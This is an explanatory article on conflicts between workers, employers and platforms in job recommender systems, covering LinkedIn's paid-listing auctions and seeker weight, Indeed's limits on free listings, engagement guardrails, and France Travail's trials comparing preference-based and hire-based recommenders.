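# Principal conflicts in AI recommender systems used for hiring and job matching

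## What a job recommender is and whose interests it can serve

A job recommender is a computer system that scores open jobs for each worker and shows the highest-scoring ones. Job boards such as Indeed, professional networks such as LinkedIn and some public employment services run them. More than 65 million job seekers a week used LinkedIn's search and recommendations, according to *Learning to Retrieve for Job Matching* (Shen, Juan and colleagues, 2024). Workers mostly use these systems for free, employers mostly pay for them, and the company that runs the site, called the platform, decides how the ranking works. A list that suits one of the three may not suit the others.

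### From millions of vacancies to one page

Running a platform's best model on every vacancy each time somebody opens the page is impractical, so job recommenders work in stages. A retrieval step first narrows tens of millions of listings to a small set by matching terms such as job title, skill and location, or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar jobs and profiles near one another. A slower, more accurate model then scores and sorts the remaining listings.

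When Shen and colleagues described LinkedIn's system, it ranked jobs in two separate flows. One used an auction to rank paid listings, which employers pay to promote. The other ranked jobs by how likely the member was to engage with them, and free listings reached the page through this flow. A blending model then merged the results and balanced the business objectives before the worker saw anything. *Scaling Up Large Language Models Serving Systems for Semantic Job Search* (Behdin, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer LinkedIn search product with much the same structure. A language model scores how well each job fits a request in ordinary words, and an auction layer then weighs relevance against engagement and business objectives.

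Recommenders learn to score matches from examples. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a LinkedIn model trained to predict whether a member applied to a job. The engineers preferred applications to clicks because people usually think about their qualifications, experience and career before applying, whereas a click may show only initial interest. Applications are also 16 times rarer than skips or clicks, so the team balanced the two classes in its training data. For paid listings, Shen and colleagues used confirmed hires, meaning members who moved to a new company after applying through LinkedIn, to work out which workers qualify for which jobs. Behdin's team trained its ranker on grades from a larger language model that followed the company's relevance policy. In all of these designs, somebody at the platform chose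 what counts as a good match.

### Principals and agents

Economists call a party who delegates a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. Delegation goes wrong when the agent has other aims or knows things the principal cannot check. Both can be true of a job recommender. A worker sees the jobs it shows but not the ones it leaves out, which is close to what economists call hidden action.

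Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this framework to AI. No contract can cover every contingency, and they argue that no objective a designer writes for a machine can either. They call the resulting mismatch "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". More important for job recommenders, LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that software has no interests of its own, only the objectives that people program into it. A human recruiter might neglect a client out of laziness or greed, but a recommender's conflicts are among the people it is supposed to serve. LaCroix therefore separates the question of which principals count from whether the objective is well specified.

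Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, divides the parties into consumers, who receive the recommendations; providers, who supply the recommended items; and the system, meaning the platform's owner. In job recommendation, these are the worker, the employer and the platform. Each has a utility, a measure of what that party gains from a given recommendation. Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2020), in *Multistakeholder Recommendation*, keep the same division and think it unlikely that the best solution for one party will be best for all. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, add third parties, such as the government agencies that enforce non-discrimination in hiring.

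Suppose a care assistant wants day shifts near home. A nursing home forty minutes away needs night staff and pays the platform for every click. A clinic down the road needs day staff, offers the same wage and has posted a free listing. She qualifies for both jobs. If the recommender ranks the night job first and she applies, the nursing home gets a suitable applicant and the platform gets its fee, but she has spent her evening applying for the worse job and may never see the better one. This is a principal conflict, in which one system serves several parties and what is best for one is worse for another.

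The standard reply, which has some force, is that a platform benefits from serving its users well. Burke holds that the owner's utility is the one to maximise, but that it depends on the utility of job seekers and employers, since a job seeker who gets poor recommendations may ignore them or move to a competitor. *A challenge-based survey of e-recruitment recommendation systems* (2022) describes how researchers often treat the platform's benefit as part of the benefit to workers and employers, reasoning that satisfied users bring in revenue. But the threat of losing workers only gives a platform reason to improve its recommendations when workers can tell that something is wrong, and the care assistant doesn't know about the clinic.

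### Why the employer usually pays

Many platforms charge one side little or nothing and earn their money from the other. *Patterns of Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Burke and Abdollahpouri, 2017) gives the example of OpenTable, where restaurants pay for each reservation and diners pay nothing. Economists call the diners the subsidy side. Burke and Abdollahpouri suggest that a recommender's results may favor one group for similar reasons, though they offer no measurements.

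In recruitment there is also a legal reason. In 1997 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted the *Private Employment Agencies Convention* (No. 181). Article 7 bars private agencies from charging workers any fees or costs, "directly or indirectly, in whole or in part". A government can authorise exceptions for certain categories of workers and for specified services if they are in the interest of the workers concerned. It must first consult the most representative employers' and workers' organisations, and it must report the exceptions to the ILO with its reasons.

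De Stefano and Wouters (2019), in *Should digital labour platforms be treated as private employment agencies?*, explain the reasons for the ban on charging workers fees. Fees can trap workers in debt, shut out those who cannot afford them, and give an intermediary a reason to keep moving people from job to job. A 1949 convention had in principle stopped agencies from charging either side, but the 1997 convention let them charge employers. The ban protects workers from a real abuse, but it also leaves the employer as the paying customer, which gives the intermediary a reason to please the employer.

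It is doubtful how much of present practice the convention explains, and charging employers looks like a business model at least as much as a legal duty. The convention binds only the states that ratify it. Verdragenbank's *Convention concerning private employment agencies*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists forty, including France, Italy and Japan but not the United States, the United Kingdom or Germany. It is also unsettled whether an online platform counts as an agency under the convention. Article 1 covers services that match job offers with applications without becoming a party to the employment, which sounds much like a job board, and De Stefano and Wouters argue that LinkedIn acts as an employment service underneath its social network. Yet in 2019 LinkedIn was charging job seekers €30 a month for a Premium account, while ZipRecruiter and Indeed charged only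 employers. A new ILO convention on platform work, concluded in June 2026, did not resolve the matter. The World Employment Confederation's *ILO Reaches Compromise on Digital Platform Work* (2026) includes a ban on charging job seekers among the provisions that the confederation, the agencies' trade body, had hoped for and did not get.

Indeed's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 7 July, state that the company "does not and will not serve as an agent of" any employer or job seeker, nor as a decision-maker for either. The terms also tell job seekers that Indeed displays job ads based on what employers pay, relevance, and other information and activity on the site. Indeed reserves the right to limit the visibility of any user's content, including job ads, in its own interest or its users'. The legal notion of agency is narrower than the economic one, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025)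 quotes the view that agency law has focused on the duty to a given principal and much less on conflicts among several. Whatever its legal effect, Indeed's denial does not change the economic relationship, because workers still rely on the company to choose which jobs they see first.

### Three routes to drift

Drift here means that the ranking moves away from the worker's interests and toward the employer's or the platform's, whether or not anyone intended it. It can happen in three ways.

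The most obvious way for a recommender to serve interests other than the worker's is through a commercial term in the score. The platform combines its estimate of how well a job suits the worker with something that depends on the employer's payment, as LinkedIn does in its auction. In the invented case, the nursing home's bid lifts its night job above the clinic's job. Because somebody wrote that term into the formula, it can in principle be removed and the ranking run again to compare the results.

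A training target that is a poor proxy for the worker's good is harder to spot, because no money appears in it. Shen and colleagues define their retrieval targets mathematically. Let *q*(*s*, *j*) equal 1 if seeker *s* meets the basic qualifications for job *j* and 0 otherwise, and let *e*(*s*, *j*) equal 1 if *s* applies to *j* and 0 otherwise. Retrieval should pick the *k* jobs with the largest total of *q* for paid listings, and the *k* jobs with the largest expected total of *e* for free ones. Wages, hours and commuting time affect these sums only by changing who qualifies or who applies. Employers want qualified applicants, and the sum for paid listings is very close to a count of them. Workers also benefit, because they waste fewer applications on jobs they can't get, but what they want from a job is included only by proxy. The gap between predicting what people do and knowing what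 is good for them is called the inversion problem.

A recommender can also create a feedback loop by learning from behaviour that its own earlier recommendations shaped. Liu and colleagues draw their training data from members' activity, which they describe as the industry standard. Members can hardly apply through the site to jobs they never see there, so earlier rankings affect later training data. In *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026) warn, in discussing bias, that effects may accumulate over repeated recommendations. The loop reinforces whatever tilt was there at the start, whichever of the three parties it favours. If that tilt came by accident from the worker's first few clicks, the list may narrow without benefiting anyone. The loop leads to drift when the tilt favours the employer or the platform.

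The routes can also affect one another. Say the nursing home's bid puts night work at the top of the care assistant's page for a month and she applies twice. Those applications go into the training data as evidence that she likes night work. The relevance score for night work then rises, so removing the bid from the formula no longer restores the list she would have seen at the beginning.

### Drift, discrimination and plain error

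Most research on harm from hiring algorithms concerns discrimination rather than drift. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, interviewed 40 job seekers, recruiters, company representatives and other staff around Denmark's largest job portal. Their working definition of unfairness was that recruiters or their software perform differently for different groups, such as age groups or genders, in ways people may consider undesirable. This definition compares workers with each other, whereas identifying drift means comparing what a worker gets with what the same worker could have had. If a platform pushes the night job on every care assistant in town, regardless of age or gender, that is drift but not discrimination.

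A recommender can also disadvantage job seekers without benefiting employers or the platform. Burke imagines a site where men click more optimistically on high-paying jobs than equally qualified women do. A recommender that bases its recommendations on those clicks will then show women lower-paying jobs.

Prediction error, by contrast, has no particular beneficiary. Shen and colleagues mention a system that matches a vacancy for a backend developer with Java skills to frontend developers who also know Java. The employer gets the wrong applicants, and the applicants waste their time. Drift can occur without any error. LaCroix observes that a system can perform almost perfectly and still pursue the goals of one group of principals at the expense of others. For example, a platform could use a model that forecasts every application correctly to place paid listings where workers are most likely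 to apply.

### What would count as evidence

Paid listings filling the top of a worker's page are little evidence of drift by themselves, since the employer who pays may also have the best job. Showing drift requires comparing the page with one of two possible baselines.

One benchmark is the list that would serve the worker best. For an example of such a comparison, *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) ranks vacancies twice for each job seeker, once by the worker's preferences and once by the chance of being hired, then checks where the top job in each ranking falls in the other. A platform's live ranking could replace either one. Deciding what "best" means is difficult. Burke notes that some people would take lower pay for flexible hours or a shorter commute, so a benchmark based on wages alone would count it as drift from the worker's interests when a recommender correctly followed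 those preferences.

The other possible baseline is an earlier version of the same system. Using it avoids having to define the ideal list in full, though one still has to judge whether the change left the worker worse off. Because vacancies change over time, a fair test runs both versions on the same workers and the same jobs. This test can't detect a ranking that has favoured employers in the same way since launch, because the two versions wouldn't differ.

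In either comparison, the direction of the gap matters as much as its size. If the jobs shown in place of a worker's better options bring the platform no extra revenue and employers no extra applicants, error is the simpler explanation.

Outsiders rarely have the data to check whose interests a recommender serves. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues observe that the usual research datasets contain little about anyone except the end user, and that platforms are often reluctant to discuss whose interests they weigh, even though weighing them is standard practice. They add that one can audit a system's results for each party separately, regardless of what its designers intended. Forster and colleagues propose building this separation into the system, with one ranking for the candidate, one for the company and one for the regulator, and a voting rule to combine them. The worker's own ranking would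 then be on file and could be compared with the list the worker saw, but so far this is only a proposal. Platforms do have plenty of data on clicks and applications, but a rise in either doesn't show that workers are well served, because a page full of well-advertised night shifts could also produce it.

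## Paid job listings on LinkedIn and Indeed

An employer's payment can raise a job's ranking and can also determine whether the job is included at all. LinkedIn's engineers have published much of the math behind how a bid raises a job's position. Between December 2025 and June 2026, Indeed narrowed the conditions under which a job appears without payment.

### LinkedIn's two pipelines

LinkedIn runs its paid and free listings for different purposes. As Shen and colleagues described it in 2024, LinkedIn uses the free (organic) pipeline mainly to attract and keep job seekers, so its engineers try to show people jobs that will interest them. In the paid (promoted) pipeline, LinkedIn charges employers for each click and aims to send them qualified applicants. The promoted pipeline's retrieval objective therefore counts the jobs a worker qualifies for, while the organic pipeline's counts the applications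 she is expected to make.

The paid objective would give the night job and the day job equal credit because the care assistant qualifies for both. The free objective would favour the day job if she usually applies for day work. This brings the free pipeline closer to her interests, but it still tracks them only loosely. Its objective counts applications, while nine in ten training examples were clicks (135 million clicks, 12 million applications and 3 million saved jobs).

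The engineers determined who qualifies for a paid job by finding pairings of attributes that recur among people who changed jobs through LinkedIn. They scored each pairing by how well it predicts a hire. For each worker, the system then adds pairings, strongest first, until it has found enough paid jobs. A worker with few good matches therefore gets weaker ones, down to a minimum quality.

In a live test, this method used about 15% more of employers' budgets than the previous one, while members' engagement stayed level. LinkedIn judged the free pipeline by other measures. In search, applications rose by 1.45% and successful search sessions by 2.37%. Neither set of results covers pay, hours or whether anyone found a better job.

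The auction ranks only paid jobs, while the engagement ranking covers both paid and free jobs. A paid listing can therefore enter the final blend through either ranking, rather than only through the engagement ranking as a free listing does.

LinkedIn has since rebuilt its search around language models. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that re-ranks the top 250 results. The model learns to reproduce a larger model's relevance grades and to predict what the member will do with each job. The separate judgement of relevance is a real change, because free jobs in the 2024 system competed on expected engagement alone.

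The engineers still had to choose how much each kind of behaviour should count in training the prediction model. They gave clicks and applications a weight of 0.4 each and dismissals 0.1. Compared with LinkedIn's older ranking model, predictions of clicks and applications improved, and predictions of dismissals got slightly worse. Dismissals are still far easier to predict than applications, but the decline affects one of the few signals a worker can use to reject a job.

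Bids still play a role despite these changes, because the job search that Behdin and colleagues described in 2025 runs an auction after the language model. A better estimate of relevance helps the worker only to the extent that the auction takes relevance into account.

### The auction score and the seeker weight

*Trading off Relevance and Revenue in the Jobs Marketplace*, by five LinkedIn employees (Pourbabaee, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), is about how much weight the auction gives to relevance. It starts from the common approach, which multiplies the employer's bid by the estimated probability that the worker will click. If employers pay per click, the product is the platform's expected income from showing the job. The platform ranks jobs by this score, highest first, a procedure called a generalised first-price auction.

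Ranking this way often puts less relevant jobs on top because their employers bid more, a problem Pourbabaee and colleagues call bid dominance. They add that an employer with few suitable candidates has reason to spend more on visibility, while a job with broad appeal needs less promotion. A vacancy may lack candidates because it requires a rare skill, in which case the few people who have that skill are glad to see it. It may also lack candidates because the shifts are bad, and the bid doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

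LinkedIn's remedy is to add a second term, *w* × *r*, to the score, which still includes the bid times the click probability, *b* × *p*. The term *r* is a model's estimate of how well the job fits the worker's preferences and qualifications. The seeker weight, *w*, is defined in the paper as the monetary gain from one more unit of relevance to that worker.

The paper gives no values for the weight and doesn't specify how the two terms combine. Adding them is the simplest reading, and it fits the definition because both terms are then amounts of money. Simple multiplication can't be right, because the weight is the same for every job on one worker's page and so would never change the order.

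Suppose the clinic starts paying for its listing too. The nursing home bids 6 dollars for its night job, A, which has a click probability of 0.05 and a relevance of 0.3. The clinic bids 2 dollars for its day job, B, which has a click probability of 0.08 and a relevance of 0.8. Job A then scores 0.30 + 0.3*w* and job B scores 0.16 + 0.8*w*.

| Seeker weight | Score of job A | Score of job B | Ranked first |
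|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.16 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.24 | A |
| 0.28 | 0.384 | 0.384 | tie |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.56 | B |

Job A ranks first until the weight on relevance exceeds 0.28, which is the 14 cents of expected income LinkedIn gives up by putting job B first, divided by the 0.5 units of relevance the worker gains. An outsider who knew every bid but not the true weight still couldn't tell which job LinkedIn would show the worker first.

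Even at a generous weight of 0.50, the clinic leads by 11 cents, and the nursing home can retake the top place by bidding more than $8.20. The weight LinkedIn chooses also affects only listings in the auction. If the clinic stopped paying, its place on the page would depend on the blending model.

### Turning the weight up and down

LinkedIn tested how the ranking responds by changing the weight for different groups of job seekers. The team expected the relevance of a group's results to follow a simple rule:

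relevance = *z* × *w*^α, with α between 0 and 1.

Here *z* measures how easily the group gets relevant results, which might be high for nurses in a large city and low for a specialist in a small town. The exponent α makes each further increase in the weight add less relevance than the last. If α were 0.5, quadrupling the weight would double relevance. The proportional gain would be the same for every group regardless of *z*, and the team could check that prediction.

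As predicted, relevance rose significantly where LinkedIn raised the weight from moderate to high and fell significantly where it cut the weight from moderate to low. This is causal evidence that the balance between money and relevance changes what workers see. It also means that LinkedIn deliberately gave some members less relevant results when they searched for work. The paper reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

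The team then used its estimate of α to set different weights for different job seekers and tested those weights in live search auctions. Relevance rose for the average and the median job seeker, and the gap between well-served and badly served people narrowed, without reducing short-term revenue. So LinkedIn could have been showing some people more relevant jobs without losing that revenue. The team measured relevance with standard ranking metrics, which are higher when relevant results appear near the top. These metrics don't measure whether anyone got a job, and the gap may have narrowed partly because results got worse for the people who had been best served.

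A second method treats the weight as an investment. Lowering it brings in more money now but may drive away job seekers, and later employers. The platform therefore chooses the weight in each period to maximise

E[Σ δ^*t* × Gain(*t*)],

where Gain is what the platform earns in period *t* and δ, a number below 1, makes later gains count for less. To solve this, the method looks at the current bids and relevance estimates, finds the weight that would be best if only today mattered, then repeats the calculation with the future included until the answer settles. The difficult part is predicting how people will respond to a given weight. LinkedIn proposed learning this through reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and feedback, but the paper reports no results from the method.

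The paper also compares two ways of using scores to order jobs on a page. The ordinary auction averages each job's score over all positions before sorting, even though click rates vary with position. The alternative uses the allocation rule from an auction design called VCG, assigning jobs to positions to maximize the total of their position-specific scores. With randomly drawn bids, click probabilities, weights and relevance estimates, the ordinary auction consistently earned more per job seeker, while the alternative ranked jobs more relevantly.

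That result is partly arithmetic. If the score is the sum of income and weighted relevance, the method that maximises it can earn less than the other only by delivering more relevance. The draws were also random, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real job seekers. But both methods used the same score, including the same seeker weight, so a platform can shift the balance between revenue and relevance by changing its sorting procedure, without changing any bid or weight.

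### Indeed's limits on free listings

Indeed recently changed which jobs can enter its ranking without payment. An employer who posts directly on the site gets three free jobs per calendar month, each visible for up to 30 days. The cap applies to jobs posted in the United States, Canada, Great Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, wherever the employer is based. *Indeed Is Just Being Indeed*, a June 2026 analyst's post from 1worktech, dates the cap to December 2025, but a late-November copy of Indeed's employer FAQ already included the rule.

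Indeed may require payment to post identical jobs in several locations, commission-only jobs, jobs from staffing agencies and jobs that are hard to fill. It may also require payment for any other reason at its sole discretion.

The next change, on 31 March 2026, affected employers who send Indeed their vacancies in bulk. Many used a single-source XML feed, a file that Indeed's computers read automatically. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported that jobs in these feeds would lose free visibility if the employer could send them through an applicant tracking system, the software companies use to manage applications. Feeds from tracking systems without an Indeed integration were exempt. Indeed also said it would keep copying vacancies from public career pages, so an employer who did nothing could still get some free traffic.

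The software companies that connect employers to Indeed described the change more bluntly. SAP's *Issues with Job posting to Indeed after March 31st* lists the removal of free postings among the symptoms customers may see, and adds that candidates will apply on Indeed instead of on the employer's career site. Lever's *Enabling and Using the Indeed Job Feed and Indeed Apply Integration* links free visibility to an integration that includes Indeed Apply, Indeed's own application form. However, *What Indeed Told Us* (Hoyt, 2026) reports that Indeed's executives told recruiters on a 2 April call that the feed rule concerned visibility and did not require employers to adopt Indeed Apply. By then, Indeed had offered more than 600 extensions to the deadline.

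In June, an Indeed spokesperson told ERE, another trade publication, that free listings would not vanish completely but that their visibility "is not guaranteed", particularly for competitive roles or locations. Indeed would also limit duplicates and reposts that make old vacancies look new. 1worktech quotes an Indeed policy statement from the same month: "The more you invest in Indeed, the more you get out of Indeed." CareerPlug's *Changes to Organic Job Visibility on Indeed*, written for users of its hiring software, warns that paid jobs with less than the recommended budget may also lose visibility.

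Indeed has given a different reason for each rule, and some reasons explain their rules better than others. The limit on duplicates directly addresses the problem of repeated listings. Indeed says the feed rule is meant to improve "reliability, data quality, and consistency", which is plausible for vacancies that come straight from an employer's own system. It says the three-job cap is for a "fair and balanced marketplace", but that reason could justify almost any number.

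Fraud is the hardest reason to assess. Indeed says it may require sponsorship to verify that a job or employer is legitimate, and a fee does make fake listings more expensive. But ERE notes that Indeed is pushing unpaid jobs down the page when it could remove the bad ones, and concludes that the change is mainly about revenue, with less fraud as a real but secondary benefit. That seems right, because a cap on free jobs restricts an honest employer's fourth vacancy more than a scammer's first. *Indeed Client Update*, from hireful, a British software company that sends jobs to Indeed, calls the limit on free visibility a "commercial decision".

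Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how these changes affected workers, and the available figures concern employers. In *When your job traffic disappears overnight*, a recruitment-marketing company's blog post, Nizam (2025) mentions employers who report losing 60–70% of their job traffic, without saying how many there were or how they measured it. Employers' traffic would fall whether workers gained from a page with fewer stale and fake jobs or lost because the best local vacancy was no longer on it. Indeed reports that, in the United States, its premium listings appear in the top three results up to twice as often as its standard paid ones and receive 2.9 times as many "quality applications" as unpaid ones.

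The care assistant can still find the clinic's free listing, because one vacancy is well within the cap. The listing slips down the results as newer jobs arrive and disappears after 30 days. The clinic must then pay to reopen it. It can write a new listing instead, but the limit on reposts that make old roles look new may apply, even if the job is still open.

Re-running Indeed's ranking without the commercial terms would not reveal this loss, because the ranking can't include listings that have left the site. The labels on the page may not help much either. Indeed states in its terms that some employers may pay, "but all Job Ads are considered advertising".

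### Free services with a floor under engagement

Indeed's cap is the same for every employer who posts directly in those five countries. *Personalizing Marketplace Policies with Competing Objectives and Constrained Experiments* (Wu and Yan, 2026) describes a job marketplace that varies its limits by type of job. The limit, which the paper calls a free-value threshold, sets how much free service a listing receives before the employer has to pay for promotion.

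The paper doesn't name the marketplace, but it is almost certainly LinkedIn. Both authors work there, and they thank Di Mo, Sophie Sheng and Wenjing Zhang, who co-wrote the LinkedIn papers on auctions and retrieval.

The goal is to get more employers to pay. Job seekers' engagement serves as a guardrail metric, a measure that a platform will not let fall below a set level while it improves another. In symbols, the system chooses a limit for each type of job to maximise

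Σ τ_Y, subject to Σ τ_V ≥ −δ,

where τ_Y is the effect on employers' payments, τ_V is the effect on job seekers' engagement, and δ is now the largest loss of engagement the company will accept. The minus sign matters. The rule permits a decline, and business stakeholders decided how large it could be. Because the constraint applies to a total, gains among some job seekers can also offset losses among others.

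Wu and Yan estimated both effects from an experiment that randomised clusters of jobs, since changing the terms for one listing affects its competitors. They found that the two effects didn't vary together across jobs. Among jobs whose employers were unlikely to pay whatever the limit, a tighter limit barely reduced engagement in some cases and reduced it a great deal in others.

They therefore ranked the jobs in two halves. The top half is ordered only by how much extra payment a tighter limit would bring, and these jobs get stricter limits. The bottom half, where there is little money to make, is ordered by the risk to engagement, and the riskiest jobs there get more generous limits than before. Compared with a system based only on payments, this cut the expected loss of engagement by more than 10% for the same commercial gain. But workers' engagement affects the order only among the jobs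 that matter least to revenue, and the only protection for the rest is the check on the total.

The team considered three policies. A conservative one carried minimal risk to engagement but brought in less money, and an aggressive one reduced engagement by more than the company was prepared to tolerate. The team recommended the third, which was designed to earn as much as possible by letting engagement fall to that limit, and the company launched it. After launch, the commercial gain came within 10% of the forecast and engagement stayed within the limit.

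A guardrail protects workers by setting a floor for engagement, but it gives no weight to engagement above that floor. A positive seeker weight, by contrast, makes every improvement in relevance count, however good the page already is. Wu and Yan chose a guardrail partly because the teams representing the two sides of the marketplace could not agree on weights, which suggests that the conflict between principals also existed inside the company. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of workers' interests, because somebody who can't find a suitable job may click on more listings than somebody who finds one at once.

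### Does long-run revenue protect workers?

Platforms can answer that they have no long-term reason to serve workers badly. Pourbabaee and colleagues argue that relevant results keep job seekers active, which attracts the employers who bring in revenue. Indeed bases its case on its pricing. In a company article on its values, Indeed's chief operating officer, Dave O'Neill, says, "When we create hires, both sides win."

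LinkedIn's test of personalised weights supports this argument, since relevance rose with no short-term loss. The argument is also convincing for faults that workers can see. Fake jobs, many duplicates and results for the wrong occupation annoy people immediately, and they can easily try another free site. ERE expects the success of Indeed's changes to depend on this, because employers go where the candidates are. If removing bad listings makes searching noticeably better, the company's and workers' interests coincide.

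A platform's long-run incentive to rank jobs well is weaker for jobs that workers never see, and it depends on how many people a worse page drives away. In the example, putting the nursing home's night job first earned 14 cents more per view. If a worker's future visits are worth 10 dollars to the platform, which discounts them by 5%, this ranking remains more profitable unless it makes more than about 1.5% of workers leave for good. At 50 dollars, the threshold falls to 0.3%. These numbers are invented, but any platform that maximises discounted income faces some such threshold, and below it the worse page is more profitable even in the long run.

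The threshold also differs between workers. LinkedIn's experimental method raises the seeker weight for groups whose results are poor. The long-run optimisation would raise it for people who would otherwise leave, because showing them relevant jobs increases revenue. The platform has little financial reason to set a high weight for somebody who has no good alternative and will keep coming back whatever the site shows her, so the workers who most need protection could get the least.

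Shen and colleagues name the retention of job seekers as an aim of the free pipeline, but retention is a poor sign of success because a worker who finds the right job stops looking, perhaps for years. The platform still benefits if the worker recommends it or the employer returns to hire again, but those benefits come later than clicks and are harder to trace to one ranking.

Payment for results could bring the interests closer, but much depends on which result the employer pays for. In October 2022 Indeed announced that it would charge per application instead of its traditional charge per click. After a backlash, the company ended the change on 18 December 2023, according to *Indeed's Pay-per-Application Pricing to End Dec. 18* (Maurer, 2023). Indeed's current reports to employers still include the cost per click. O'Neill's claim that both sides win is about hires, which neither type of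 charge measures.

Wu and Yan may provide direct evidence of long-term effects. Their published results cover only the short term, so the marketplace is keeping some of its listings on the old policy for several months to compare job seekers' retention. If retention falls under the new policy, workers have noticed the difference and the policy will eventually hurt the platform. If it doesn't, the result will be harder to interpret, because people who never saw the missing jobs would have had no reason to leave.

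## Two experiments at the French public employment service

France Travail, the French public employment service, has no advertisers, so its rankings have no revenue terms like those LinkedIn and Indeed use. But its choice of what its job recommender should learn to predict can also work against the worker's interests. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* reports two trials, in 2022 and 2023, in which nearly 50,000 job seekers received lists of vacancies from different recommenders. The researchers, one of whom works at France Travail, estimated how much each list was worth to the people who received it.

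### Two recommenders that rarely agree

The researchers began with two systems. One of them, U-rec, copies the main features of the service's own matching tool and relies on job seekers' stated preferences, such as the occupation they want, the lowest wage they would accept and how far they would travel. U-rec scores each vacancy from 0 to 1 on every criterion, then takes a weighted average. Occupation and skills each carry about a third of the weight, distance 10%, the wage 6.6%, working hours 3.3% and the type of contract 0.3%. Job seekers state working hours only as full-time or part-time, so the care assistant's wish for day shifts wouldn't count. A few criteria, such as diplomas and driving licences, are the employer's requirements.

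Even if the preferences are the worker's own, the employment service sets their weights. When the researchers estimated the weights from what job seekers in transport and logistics clicked on and applied for, distance mattered about as much as occupation. In U-rec, distance counts less than a third as much as occupation.

The other system, Vadore.0, is a neural network that learned from past hires. It was trained to score the vacancy each person was hired for above vacancies that hadn't led to a hire. In a test on hires from late 2019, the job a person got was among Vadore.0's top 100 about 57% of the time, compared with about 5% for a ranking that applied fixed weights to the stated criteria.

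The researchers read a U-rec score mainly as a sign of how much the worker would like the job, and a Vadore.0 score mainly as the chance that an application would succeed. They acknowledge that each score probably contains some of both, since a hire requires a willing applicant and a willing employer.

The researchers compared the two systems' rankings of the 18,873 open vacancies in transport and logistics for 60,299 job seekers in that sector. On average, the job that ranked first for hiring chance ranked 2,027th by stated preference, and the job that ranked first by stated preference ranked 4,403rd for hiring chance. Extreme cases raise these averages, but even the medians, 381st and 3,093rd, are much further down than most people would scroll. The typical top job by stated preference scored 0.98 out of 1 on the worker's criteria and offered a 2% chance of success, compared with 0.46 and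 6% for the typical top job by hiring chance.

It isn't obvious which list serves the worker better. Ranking jobs by her chance of being hired leans towards the employer's view of the match, because the employer decides who gets the job. But she gains little from a list of attractive jobs if none of the employers would hire her.

### A score for the worker's welfare

The researchers used a model of job search to work out how the two considerations should combine. In the model, a worker looks at vacancies one at a time. Each job would give her some utility, *U*, which covers everything she values about it, and she knows the chance, *p*, that an application would succeed. Applying costs her time and effort, *k*, and a rejection costs her something in morale, *R*. She applies if the job's utility is above a threshold:

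*U*\*(*p*) = *rV* − *R* + (*k* + *R*)/*p*.

Here *rV* is what she can expect per period if she stays unemployed and keeps looking, and *k* and *R* are in the same per-period units. The last term counts against jobs she is unlikely to get. With a 2% chance of being hired, she needs fifty applications on average to get one job, and with a 6% chance she needs about seventeen, so the 2% job has to be a good deal better to be worth applying for.

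The difference between a job's utility and the threshold is its surplus, Δ = *U* − *U*\*(*p*). Workers also have personal tastes that no dataset records. If those tastes follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve, the chance *a* that she applies is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where σ measures how much tastes vary. The value to her of seeing the vacancy is the hiring chance multiplied by the average surplus, counting zero for the cases in which she wouldn't apply. That comes to *p* × σ × log(1 + e^(Δ/σ)), with a natural logarithm. Because 1 − *a* equals 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)), the expression simplifies, apart from the constant σ, to

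welfare score = *p* × −log(1 − *a*).

This form is convenient because a platform can estimate both chances from its own records of applications and hires, without asking workers how much they would enjoy each job.

Suppose the care assistant could see three jobs. Job A is a day post at a popular hospital, which she would quite likely apply for but probably wouldn't get. Job B is the night job at the nursing home, where the employer is keen to hire her but she isn't keen on the job. Job C is the day job at the clinic.

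| Job | Hiring chance | Application chance | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (hospital, days) | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.0071 |
| B (nursing home, nights) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.0031 |
| C (clinic, days) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.0112 |

Ranking by the chance of being hired puts the night job first, and ranking by the chance that the job seeker applies puts the hospital first. The welfare score puts the clinic first, although the clinic leads on neither measure, and puts the night job a distant last.

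This is a simple form of the inversion problem. Because applying is a yes-or-no decision, an application shows that the job was worth applying for but not how much the worker expected to gain. She also gains only if the employer hires her, so two jobs that attract her equally can be worth very different amounts to her. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* takes the term from the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and his co-authors, who were concerned with frictions that separate what people do from what they are trying to achieve. In the French model, the problem arises even though the worker knows exactly what she wants and what her chances are.

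A simpler rule would multiply the two chances to get the probability that the worker both applies and gets the job. In the example, it produces the same order as the welfare score. The rules diverge only when application chances are high. A job with a hiring chance of 0.02 and an application chance of 0.80 has a smaller product (0.016) than one with chances of 0.05 and 0.35 (0.0175). But its welfare score is higher (0.032 against 0.022), because a worker who is 80% likely to apply despite a 2% chance of being hired must expect a large gain from the job. Real application chances in the trials were below 1% per vacancy. At that level the two scores differ by about half a percent at most, so the simple product does nearly as well.

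### The 2022 and 2023 trials

In March 2022 the researchers emailed 102,314 job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 took part. In June 2023 they invited 150,000, and 30,973 took part. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one recommender, and the participant saw ten vacancies from it and rated some of them out of ten. Everybody received recommendations, so the researchers could compare recommenders but couldn't establish whether a recommender is better than none. Only about a fifth of those invited took part, and they may have been more open to recommendations than the rest.

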